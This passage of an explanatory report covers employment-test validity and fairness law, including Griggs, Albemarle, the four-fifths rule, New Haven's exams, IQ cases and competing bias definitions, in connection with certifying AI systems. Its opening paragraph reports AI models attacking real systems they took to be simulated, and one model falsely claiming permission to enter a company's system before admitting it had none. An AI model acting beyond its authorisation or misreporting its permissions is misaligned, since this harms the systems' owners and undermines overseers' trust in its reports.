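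The incidents also show that a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this claim largely on what the models had said, and later withdrew it as too strong. When researchers asked another of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, whether it had permission to enter a real company's system, it said yes in 75 percent of trials. When they then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

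Four incidents are too few to calculate a validity coefficient, and even counting them was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three. The fourth was in a set of records that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A developer that had searched less thoroughly would have found fewer incidents, and its tests would have looked more accurate.

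## What did the courts demand of institutions that tested people?

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer whose test excluded Black workers much more often than white workers had to show that the test was related to the job. Later decisions defined what counted as evidence of this. Courts also, on other grounds, stopped employers from asking applicants about religion or probing for mental illness, and stopped Florida from treating an IQ score as exact. Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning the 1971 rule, although the statute behind it remains in force.

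### Two tests at a power station

Duke Power's Dan River plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in the four white departments. In 1955 it began requiring a high school diploma for most of the better jobs. When it stopped reserving those departments for whites, it extended the diploma rule to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor.

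Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day, Duke Power added two tests to the high school diploma it required of new employees who wanted to work outside its Labor department. The tests were the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. From September, existing employees without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by passing both tests. The company set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of those graduates would have failed.

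Thirteen of the Black workers sued. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) cites the 1960 census, in which 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The opinion gives no pass rates for the plant itself, but it cites another case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. In that case, 58 percent of white test-takers and 6 percent of Black test-takers had passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. The Court linked the gap to the inferior education Black workers had received in segregated schools.

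Duke Power had almost no evidence that its requirements were useful. A vice president testified that the company had expected them to improve the workforce in general, but nobody had studied whether they had. White employees hired without diplomas before the rule continued to do satisfactory work. Between July 1965 and November 1966, their share of the promotions given to white workers nearly matched their share of the white workforce.

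The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate, and the court of appeals thought this made the requirements lawful. The Supreme Court disagreed, 8 to 0. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, not just the motives behind them. If a requirement excluded Black workers, the employer had to show that it was related to job performance. Lawyers call this a disparate impact claim, meaning a challenge to a rule that is neutral in form but excludes one protected group much more than another.

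Duke Power also pointed out that Title VII expressly allows "any professionally developed ability test" that an employer doesn't design, intend or use to discriminate. The Senate had rejected an earlier version after opponents objected that it would protect any professionally designed test, "whether it was a good test or not". The EEOC read the final version as covering only job-related tests. The Court agreed, holding that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

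This is what testers mean when they say that validity depends on a test's use. The Wonderlic might well have predicted success in some jobs, but Duke Power lost because it had not shown that the test did so in the jobs for which the company required it.

### What was wrong with Albemarle's study

In *Griggs*, the Court did not explain how an employer should prove that a test is job-related. It took up that question in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a case about a North Carolina paper mill with about 650 workers. The mill had reserved its skilled jobs for whites until 1964. Applicants for many of those jobs had to score 100 on the Beta Examination, a civilian test derived from the army's Beta, and 18 on the Wonderlic. The company took the Wonderlic cutoff from national norms. A plant official said the company had not checked the Wonderlic at the mill, mainly because of the expense.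 Some white workers in senior jobs could not pass the tests and were not required to.

Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a validation study. Plant officials then carried it out without supervision. They tested 105 employees, only four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors who didn't know the scores compared each employee with the others in the group, and the psychologist correlated the scores with the supervisors' rankings. These are the results for four of the ten groups:

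| Job group | Employees | Beta | Wonderlic, form A | Wonderlic, form B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mill, third to fifth hands | 21 | .43 | .81 | .60 |
| Power plant operators and helpers | 12 | .34 | .75 | .66 |
| Paper mill stock room | 8 | -.50 | .00 | .00 |
| Wood yard, chipper and chain operators | 6 | .76 | -.25 | 1.00 |

The trial judge accepted the study as proof. The U.S. Supreme Court found four defects in it.

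Albemarle used the tests for more jobs than the results supported. Scores on the Beta had a statistically significant correlation with the supervisors' rankings in only three of the job groups. The two forms of the Wonderlic were supposed to be interchangeable, but in the wood yard scores on one matched the rankings perfectly while scores on the other had a slight negative correlation with them. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer could extend a result to jobs outside the study only if they did not differ significantly from those in it, but nobody had analysed what skills any of the jobs required.

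The rankings were too vague. Officials had asked the supervisors to decide who "did a better job", whatever job each person was doing. One supervisor might have been thinking of speed and another of obedience. The Court could not tell what they had considered, or whether they had applied any consistent standard. Cronbach and Meehl had illustrated the same weakness with the psychiatrist and the crooked blotter.

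Most employees in the study were near the top of their lines of promotion, while the company was using the tests to choose beginners. A test that identifies good senior operators may not identify people who could do an entry-level job. The Court allowed an employer to test applicants for a higher job if most new workers would probably reach that job within a reasonable time. But the trial judge had made no finding about how quickly Albemarle promoted people or how much they learned at work.

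The study also tested the wrong people. Nearly all were experienced white workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. The Court accepted that Albemarle probably couldn't have studied Black workers in the senior jobs, because it had kept them out of those jobs for years. But the company had not shown that it couldn't study them in the lower jobs. Even where such a study was impossible, the guidelines treated evidence from one group as provisional for another.

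In a footnote, the Court added that plant officials had run the study just before the trial, without neutral oversight. It said that judges should take great care in examining such studies, because the company had an interest in the result.

The patchiness of the results is the least convincing of these objections, because small groups produce erratic correlations. If a test's true correlation with performance were .30 everywhere, a study of 12 workers could easily show anything from about -.3 to .7. From 1977 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of the apparent variation between workplaces was due to this kind of chance, and that evidence from many workplaces could be combined. About half of Albemarle's 30 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two, so the tests probably did have some connection with the rankings. Testing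 more workers would have shown how strong that connection was, but not what the supervisors were ranking or how the tests worked for beginners.

The Court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide on a remedy. It also held that good faith alone did not excuse an employer from compensating workers for lost pay. Even if a test was job-related, workers could still win by showing that another method of selection would serve the employer's needs with less racial effect. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but worried that few employers could afford the studies the guidelines described, and that strict enforcement would push them into hiring by quota.

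### The limits of *Griggs*

The rule in *Griggs* comes from a statute. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, relied on the Constitution instead. They challenged Test 21, a test of verbal ability that Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Court held that a racially unequal result doesn't violate the Constitution unless the government intended to discriminate.

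The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Washington v. Davis* also accepted less evidence of validity than in *Albemarle*. According to Justice William Brennan's dissent, the majority considered Test 21 validated because people with higher scores did better in police training courses. Brennan thought the police should have to show a connection with police work. A verbal test may predict classroom marks because classrooms also rely on verbal tests, and that correlation wouldn't show that high scorers make better officers.

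In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for permanent promotion to supervisor to pass a written test, and 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80 percent of white candidates. The agency then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23 percent) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14 percent). It argued that this overall result, the "bottom line," defeated any complaint about the test.

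The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four, reasoning that Title VII protects individuals and that a Black candidate who failed an unjustified test gained nothing when someone else was promoted. The dissenters replied that a disparate-impact claim is about how an employer treats a group, so the employer should be able to answer it with figures about the group. China's standard for chatbots judges them by totals, which is similar to the logic the majority rejected.

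### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines tell employers when a difference in pass rates between groups calls for an explanation, and how to justify the test if it does. They accept evidence based on a criterion, on content or on a construct, a distinction psychologists had made since 1954.

To find out whether a difference is large enough to matter, enforcement agencies usually apply the four-fifths rule. They divide each group's pass rate by the rate of the group that did best. Suppose that 60 of 100 white applicants pass a test and 40 of 100 Black applicants do:

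0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

The result is below 0.80, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. At least 48 of the 100 Black applicants would have to pass for the ratio to reach 0.80. The ratio was 0.10 in the EEOC case cited in *Griggs* and 0.68 in *Teal*.

An employer can legally keep a test with a ratio below 0.80 if it validates the test, or it can look for another with less adverse impact. A ratio above 0.80 doesn't guarantee that a test is legal, because the rule is only a rough guide and ignores the number of people tested. If just ten people in each group had applied and six and four had passed, the ratio would still be 0.67, but two groups with equal chances of passing would differ by at least that much about half the time. With 100 people in each group, the same gap in pass rates would occur less than 1 percent of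 the time. The Guidelines therefore allow agencies to disregard a low ratio based on small numbers and to act on a higher one if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. If 600 of 1,000 applicants passed in one group and 500 of 1,000 in the other, the ratio would be 0.83, although chance would almost never produce such a gap.

The rule's result also depends on whether the agency compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98 percent of one group and 80 percent of another pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.82, which looks acceptable, but members of the second group fail ten times as often.

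### New Haven's promotion exams

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58 percent), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32 percent), so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. No Black candidate for either rank scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared that Black firefighters would sue, so it threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, who had expected the results to earn them promotions, then sued the city.

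Title VII forbade the city both to use an unjustified test with a disparate impact and to treat people differently because of their race. The city had discarded the test results because of the race of those who did well. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an employer in this position may act on race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

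The Supreme Court found that New Haven lacked strong evidence that it would be liable for discrimination if it used the results of its fire department promotion examinations. The racial gap in pass rates was large enough to start a lawsuit, but the city would have lost only if the examinations were unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally valid alternative. The company that wrote the examinations had interviewed and observed fire officers and was ready to supply evidence that the examinations were valid, but the city never accepted the offer. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the city had good reason to doubt the examinations. The written part counted for 60 percent of the score because of an old agreement with the union, and other cities relied more on exercises that simulated command at a fire.

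Both sides had a point about the examinations, so the timing of any change mattered a great deal. Before anyone took them, the city could have studied different weightings and chosen the one that best identified good officers. Once it knew the winners' names and races, almost any change would look like an attempt to replace them.

### Questions about religion and mental illness

A test can also be unlawful because of the questions it contains. Target stores in California gave applicants for security guard jobs a questionnaire called Psychscreen. It combined two personality inventories, one of which was the MMPI, whose "psychopathic deviate" scale Cronbach and Meehl discussed. Applicants had to mark 704 statements true or false. Some concerned religion, such as whether there is only one true faith, and others concerned sexual attraction. Target received ratings of traits such as emotional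 stability, but not the individual answers.

In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson* (1991), a case named after Target's parent company, a California appeals court found that Target's questions to applicants for guard jobs violated their privacy under the state constitution and broke state employment law. The court agreed that Target had an interest in employing stable guards, but found that Target hadn't shown that asking about religious beliefs or sexual orientation served that interest. The parties settled while the case was before California's Supreme Court, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

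Rent-A-Center gave Illinois employees who wanted promotion to management a set of tests that included 502 questions from the MMPI, and refused to promote anyone with too many "deviations". The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees, but the company argued that it had scored the MMPI for vocational purposes, not to make a diagnosis. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the test was still a medical examination, because psychologists had designed it at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it would hurt the prospects of people with a mental disorder.

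Neither group of plaintiffs had to show that a racial group did worse. High validity would not have fully answered their claims either, because people can have a right to keep information private even if it would help an employer. Congress had taken a similar view of lie detectors in 1988, when it barred most private employers from using them.

### A score that Florida treated as exact

In *Hall v. Florida*, the Supreme Court struck down Florida's strict IQ cutoff of 70 for intellectual disability. Nobody in the case disputed that IQ tests were relevant. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number," and objected that Florida relied on a scientific measurement while ignoring what scientists said about its error. The cutoff had kept courts from hearing how a person copes with everyday life, which clinicians also consider.

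Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that Florida let defendants take several tests, which reduces the risk that one unlucky score will decide the case. He also thought the majority had let professional associations, whose views change, settle a constitutional question. In 2016 Florida's Supreme Court reduced Hall's sentence to life in prison.

Alito's point about repeated tests led to *Hamm v. Smith*. Joseph Clifton Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. According to the journalist Amy Howe, writing before the argument in December 2025, Alabama argued that the lower court had looked too much at individual scores, when the five together showed that Smith was not intellectually disabled, and Smith replied that the court had not relied on any single score.

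Whether Smith's five scores are consistent with a true score of 70 depends on what one assumes. Their average is 74.6. If each score has a standard error of 2.3 points and the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of only about one point, and a true score of 70 looks very unlikely. This favours Alabama. But a low average over five tests is rarer than a low score on one. If IQ tests correlate .80 with each other, about 4.5 percent of people would score 74.6 or less on one test, but only about 3 percent would average that or less over five. Compared with other people's five-test averages, Smith's is equivalent to an IQ of about 72, with a standard error of about three points, so a true score of 70 is quite possible.

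The Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* on 21 May 2026. The five-to-four vote left in place the ruling that Alabama may not execute Smith, according to News From The States' *US Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate execution*. In a concurring opinion joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, Sotomayor (2026) explained that the evidence and the course of the litigation made this the wrong case for settling how to combine the scores. The Congressional Research Service notes that six justices wrote or joined separate opinions, so the disagreement is likely to return.

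### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 1989, the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that workers had to prove that a practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required employers to prove that a practice with such an effect is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".

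President Trump set out to end disparate-impact enforcement with Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which told agencies to give such cases low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission stopped using disparate impact in discrimination cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

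The most important change for employment tests came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives the office's reasoning.

The opinion begins with the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. *Washington v. Davis* established that this doesn't guarantee equal results. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another. If an employer can be sued over any such difference and can defend itself only with an expensive study, it has a strong incentive to adjust its decisions until the racial figures look right. New Haven did this when it discarded its examination results. Because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers into doing so either.

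The Office of Legal Counsel proposed reading Title VII's disparate-impact provisions narrowly, as a way of exposing hidden intentional discrimination, so that courts would not have to strike them down. On this reading, "business necessity" would require only that a practice be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements would be presumed job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. Workers would also have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that an alternative would have less impact and be just as effective, taking its cost into account.

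The opinion criticizes the Guidelines' validation rules in particular. It counts 34 essential items that an employer must document for a criterion-related validity study, 19 for a content validity study and 25 for a construct validity study. The Guidelines require validation only for procedures with an adverse impact, but an employer often has to sort its applicants by race to find out whether a procedure has one.

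Recent decisions give this argument some support. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that disparate-impact liability without safeguards might lead to quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and it asked courts to treat Title VII in much the same way.

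Defenders of the older rule can point to the statute. In 1991 Congress required employers to prove business necessity, and a presumption that tests are job-related shifts much of that burden back to the worker. Congress also used the word "necessity", and it said it was adopting the concept from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. In one of those decisions, *Albemarle*, the Court held that a professionally designed study of a well-known aptitude test was not enough to prove the test was job-related.

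In *Griggs*, Duke Power used an aptitude test and a high school graduation requirement, both of which are on the opinion's list of presumptively job-related practices. The vice president's belief that they would improve the workforce might well count as a rational business purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. That may be a fair inference, but the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and Burger wrote that good intent would not make the tests lawful anyway.

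The older rule doesn't require an employer to choose by race, either. An employer can validate its test, as New Haven's contractor offered to do, or switch to a better one before it knows who will pass. *Ricci* already protects people whose employer discards their results without strong evidence. The opinion's argument about cost is more persuasive, especially for small firms, but cheaper forms of validation would address it without presuming that a test works.

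The opinion's constitutional argument about pressure on employers is serious, but its account of what *Griggs* and the 1991 Act require is much weaker. The courts will make the final decision, since the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind judges.

Agencies soon acted on it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for hiring federal employees, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations in a rule that took effect on 31 July. OPM said agencies must still use job-related practices based on sound job analysis. The rule changes little in practice for private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

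The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines themselves. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. By 20 October the plan was with the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule had been reported by early December.

Title VII would remain in force if the Guidelines were rescinded. Workers and state agencies could still sue, and employers would still need to show business necessity, but they would lose the official method that courts have long accepted for showing it. The National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep their validation records. Judges may keep applying the Guidelines' principles, and some states and cities are making their own rules stricter.

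Proving a disparity may become harder as well. On 21 July the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workers. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the agency has used this information since the 1960s to guide enforcement and some investigations. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas said the reports might encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The reports can help investigators decide where to look, but they can't establish that a test caused a disparity because they don't record who passed it.

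### Who could challenge an AI value certificate?

An AI system can't sue under Title VII, as Willie Griggs did, because the law protects people at work, and a model that fails a neutrality test is neither an employee nor a member of a protected group. It also has no privacy that a test could invade or disability that a test could reveal. A company or person with their own legal interest would have to bring any challenge.

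The most likely challenger is a developer or reseller that loses a government contract. In the United States, a bidder can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the agency departed from its stated criteria or judged the bids unreasonably. The bidder must prove this, whereas Duke Power had to justify its test. A company whose contract the government ends for default is in a stronger position, because the government must prove the default. But federal contracts usually let the government end them for its convenience, and GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, so an agency may never need to defend its test.

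A developer might also argue that a finding of "ideological content" punishes a viewpoint and violates the First Amendment. But the government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy than when it regulates speech. The developer's best evidence would probably be two models that lean equally far left and right, only one of which passes. The agency would then have trouble describing its test as neutral.

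*Albemarle* suggests other flaws a challenger should look for. The agency may have tested an older version of the model, or tested it without the instructions and tools that employees use. Its graders may have had no clearer idea of "objectivity" than Albemarle's supervisors had of what counted as doing a better job. Rewording the questions may change the result, as switching between the two forms of the Wonderlic did in the wood yard. Or the agency may have accepted tests the vendor ran on its own product. To prove any of this, a challenger would need the questions, the answers and the grading rules. GSA's final clause doesn't expressly promise them, though a formal protest can require an agency to disclose much of its record to the other side's lawyers.

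The opposite mistake, in which a biased or dishonest model passes, is harder to bring before a court. A losing competitor could protest, and an insider could sue under the False Claims Act, which lets private people act on the government's behalf against contractors who knowingly make false claims for payment. Memo M-26-04 may help such a plaintiff by telling agencies to make the neutrality terms "material to eligibility and payment", because the Act covers only material falsehoods. The plaintiff would still need evidence, such as internal test results, that the vendor knew its statements were false. If the vendor promised only reasonable efforts, a biased model would not by itself make the promise false.

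A job applicant rejected by a certified model could sue the employer under Title VII, using the employer's pass rates for each group as evidence. The certificate would be a weak defence under *Griggs*, because a finding that a model is neutral in general doesn't show that its scores predict performance in that job. Most other people harmed by a certified model would have to sue the company that made or used it, under ordinary consumer or injury law, and would have no obvious way to make the certifier justify its test.

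## When is a test biased, and who decides?

*Griggs* made employers justify a test that excluded Black applicants much more often than white applicants, but unequal pass rates don't by themselves show that a test is biased. The groups may differ in the skill the test measures, perhaps because they went to different schools. In 1979 a federal judge in California barred schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in special classes. Nine months later a federal judge in Chicago allowed the same kind of tests for the same purpose. Psychologists had already shown that two leading definitions of a fair test usually conflict, so somebody has to choose between them. The choice is even harder for a test of an AI system's political neutrality, because people disagree about what a neutral answer is.

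### Two judges and the same IQ tests

California ran special classes for children it called "educable mentally retarded". The classes taught few academic skills, and children tended to stay in them. Black children made up 10 percent of the state's pupils but about 25 percent of the pupils in these classes. Under a 1970 law, a child normally needed an IQ of about 70 or less to be placed in one. About 15 percent of Black children scored that low, compared with about 2 percent of all children. Black children's average score was about 15 points below white children's.

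In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Judge Robert Peckham held that the state had to show that IQ tests could identify Black children who belonged in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". He found that the tests' validity for Black children had been "assumed, not established". Publishers had developed the tests on white children, and David Wechsler, who created the most important of them, wrote in 1944 that his norms could not be used for Black Americans. Publishers later added Black children to the samples that set the average score but changed few of the questions. Yet they had revised the Stanford-Binet when boys and girls scored differently. Testers had evidently decided that the gap between boys and girls was a fault in the test, but that the gap between Black and white children was not.

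California argued that IQ scores predicted how well children would do at school. Peckham replied that an employer may reject someone who will probably do the job badly, but a school is supposed to teach a child who is doing badly. A class with little academic teaching would also make a prediction of failure come true.

He added that the tests predicted grades less well for Black children. In one study the correlation was .14 for 201 Black children and .25 for 430 white children, and in another the correlations were .20 and .46. The difference in the first study could easily be chance. A lower correlation also doesn't show that a test underestimates a group, because the extra errors can go in either direction. An appeals court later affirmed part of Peckham's ruling and reversed part of it, as the California Department of Education notes.

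In Chicago, Black children made up 62 percent of pupils and 82 percent of those in similar classes. In *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980), Judge John Grady heard several of the same expert witnesses as Peckham but found neither side's experts convincing enough to rely on. He went through the questions on three tests himself.

Grady found nine items that were biased or too suspect to use. One asked the colour of rubies, and another asked what a stomach does. A psychologist testified that many Black children answered the stomach question with "It growls" because they were poor and often hungry. The Stanford-Binet asked young children which of two people was "prettier". Both judges objected to a question about what to do when a much smaller child starts a fight. The approved answer was not to hit back, and Black six- and seven-year-olds got the question wrong more than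 twice as often as white children did.

Grady thought nine items among hundreds would almost never change a child's placement, especially since schools also considered other evidence. In one sample, 46 percent of the children with IQs from 55 to 59 were not placed in the special classes. He also noted that Black children scored lower on average on every item. If cultural bias explained the whole gap, all 328 items on one of the tests would have to be biased, which he thought was very unlikely to happen by accident. He found it a more persuasive explanation that poverty had deprived many children of early intellectual stimulation.

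For Grady, bias meant questions that favoured white children, and the families had to prove that the tests contained them. Peckham also thought the questions were biased, but he put more weight on whether the state could justify what it did with the scores. Even when a test's questions are fair, its scores can be a poor reason to take a child out of ordinary lessons. The two girls named in the Chicago case had spent years in classes for children with intellectual disabilities before a new evaluation found that they had normal intelligence and learning disabilities. Grady blamed poor interpretation of their scores rather than biased questions.

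Reading the questions is also an unreliable way to find bias. Testers can instead compare people of equal ability from different groups and see whether one group still does worse on a particular question, which they call differential item functioning. But they usually measure ability by the total score on the same test, so the method can miss a disadvantage that affects every question. For example, a child who distrusts the examiner might lose points throughout. Grady's argument about the 328 items overlooked this possibility.

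### Cleary and Thorndike

Psychologists had been looking for a definition of bias that didn't depend on a judge's impression of the questions. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the search to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prompted researchers to ask how to measure discrimination by a test.

In 1968, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed an influential definition of test bias. She considered a test biased against a group if members of that group consistently do better than their scores predict, and biased in their favour if they consistently do worse. An unbiased test score should therefore predict the same outcome in every group. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias against Black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades than Black students went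 on to earn.

Cleary's definition takes the outcome as given. If professors marked Black students unfairly, an accurate test would appear to overestimate them.

In 1971 Robert Thorndike, who later testified for California in *Larry P.*, proposed judging how an institution uses a test. Under his standard, the number of people selected divided by the number who would succeed should be the same in every group.

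Suppose test scores correlate .5 with job performance in each of two groups. The second group averages one standard deviation lower on the test and half a standard deviation lower on performance. Both measures follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group. The employer sets the cut score and the standard for success at the first group's averages.

Measure everything in standard deviations from the first group's averages. The predictions are then:

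First group: predicted performance = 0.5 × score

Second group: predicted performance = −0.5 + 0.5 × (score + 1) = 0.5 × score

The two formulas are the same, so a given score predicts the same performance in either group. By Cleary's definition the test is unbiased. But these are the results of using it:

| Of every 100 applicants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 50 | 16 |
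| Would succeed in the job | 50 | 31 |
| Pass and would succeed | 33 | 10 |
| Pass but would not succeed | 17 | 6 |
| Fail but would succeed | 17 | 21 |

In the first group, the employer accepts as many people as would succeed. In the second, it accepts only about half as many as would succeed, so by Thorndike's definition it is using the test unfairly.

The employer could meet Thorndike's standard by lowering the second group's cut score by half a standard deviation, so that 31 of every 100 applicants in that group passed. It would then accept someone from the second group with a score of −0.4 and reject someone from the first with a score of −0.1, although the rejected applicant would probably do the job better.

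Nancy Cole proposed a third definition in 1973, under which people who would succeed should have the same chance of passing whatever their group. With a single cut score, that chance is 67 percent in the first group and 32 percent in the second. To make the chances equal, the employer would have to pass about 43 of every 100 applicants from the second group. The three definitions therefore require 16, 31 or 43 passes per 100 applicants from that group, on the same test.

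Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well. In the example, a test that satisfies Cleary must have this gap in scores:

gap in scores = gap in performance ÷ validity coefficient

The gap in scores is twice the gap in performance when the validity coefficient is .5, and four times the gap in performance when it is .25. A less valid test can therefore exclude more of the lower-scoring group and still count as unbiased. Under Thorndike's definition, the gap in scores should be no larger than the gap in performance.

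More data about the test cannot settle which definition to use. Cleary's definition protects an applicant from losing a place to someone with poorer prospects, while Thorndike's and Cole's protect capable members of a low-scoring group from bearing more than their share of the test's mistakes.

### Scoring within racial groups

The US government had to make this choice for the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that public employment offices used to decide which job seekers to send to employers. The Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, wanted many more employers to use the results. But Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below, so employers who relied on raw scores would risk disparate impact claims.

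In the early 1980s the service began to rank applicants within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. It converted each applicant's raw score to a percentile within their own group, and offices referred people in order of these percentiles. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), Gottfredson gives the example of a raw score of 300 for a family of skilled jobs, which became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

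Employers received the adjusted scores without learning an applicant's group or the size of the adjustment, and nobody told applicants that their race affected their scores. The Justice Department threatened to sue the Employment Service for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the service agreed not to expand the system until a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed it.

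The National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) estimated the battery's average validity coefficient at .30. If anything, the test slightly overestimated Black workers' job performance, so by Cleary's definition it was not biased against them.

The report's chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* shows why the committee did not stop there. It used a study of 136 carpenters who were already employed. Their supervisors had rated them, and the committee divided both the ratings and the test scores into high and low:

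| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 |
| Good workers who failed | 11 | 8 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 |
| Poor workers who failed | 11 | 24 |

Among those who passed, 13 percent of the white carpenters and 38 percent of the Black carpenters were poor workers, which suggests the test was too generous to Black carpenters. But among the good workers, 15 percent of the white carpenters and 50 percent of the Black carpenters failed, which suggests it was too harsh on them. Both calculations are correct. The percentages for Black carpenters are rough, since only 16 were good workers and only 13 passed. All four percentages also depend on the supervisors having rated people fairly.

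The committee then estimated how the adjustment would affect referrals and the test's ability to predict performance. If an office referred the top fifth of majority applicants, it would refer about 4 percent of minority applicants using raw scores and 20 percent using scores ranked within groups. In one calculation, the adjustment lowered the correlation between scores and performance only from .22 to .20. In another, which assumed that the test overestimated Black workers' performance, the correlation fell from .23 to .18. The committee warned that such a drop would matter more to an employer with ten or twenty good candidates for each job.

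The committee recommended that the service keep adjusting scores. It reasoned that the test's mistakes should not fall most heavily on groups that discrimination had already harmed, and that preventing this would cost employers little. It also suggested a version in which the adjustment would shrink as tests improved:

points added = (1 − validity coefficient²) × gap between the groups' average scores

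This closes 91 percent of the gap when the coefficient is .3, but would close only 19 percent if it were .9. The committee also called hiding the adjustment from applicants deceptive. It wanted each report to name the comparison group and give the applicant's chance of doing the job better than average.

Gottfredson objects that the committee presented a political preference as a scientific finding. An imperfect test rejects capable people in every racial group, but the adjustment helped only Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. The committee had justified the adjustment by the unfairness to capable people who failed, but among Black applicants, those with the highest scores gained most, because offices referred people from the highest score down.

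This is a serious objection to the remedy, but a weaker one to the committee's account of the problem, because the test did reject a larger share of good Black workers. The committee had also acknowledged that psychological measurement alone couldn't settle what was fair. Ranking everyone by raw score is also a choice about fairness, though it looks neutral.

Congress decided the matter two years later. By Gottfredson's account, EEOC staff used the committee's reasoning to press large companies to adjust their scores, and similar language appeared in the record of a 1990 civil rights bill that the president vetoed. The sponsors of the next bill were already denying that it would create quotas, and accepted a ban on adjusting scores by race, sex or ethnicity. The ban became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, the same law that confirmed disparate impact claims. Employers therefore had to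 justify tests with unequal results but could not equalize the results by adjusting the scores.

### The same definitions in machine learning

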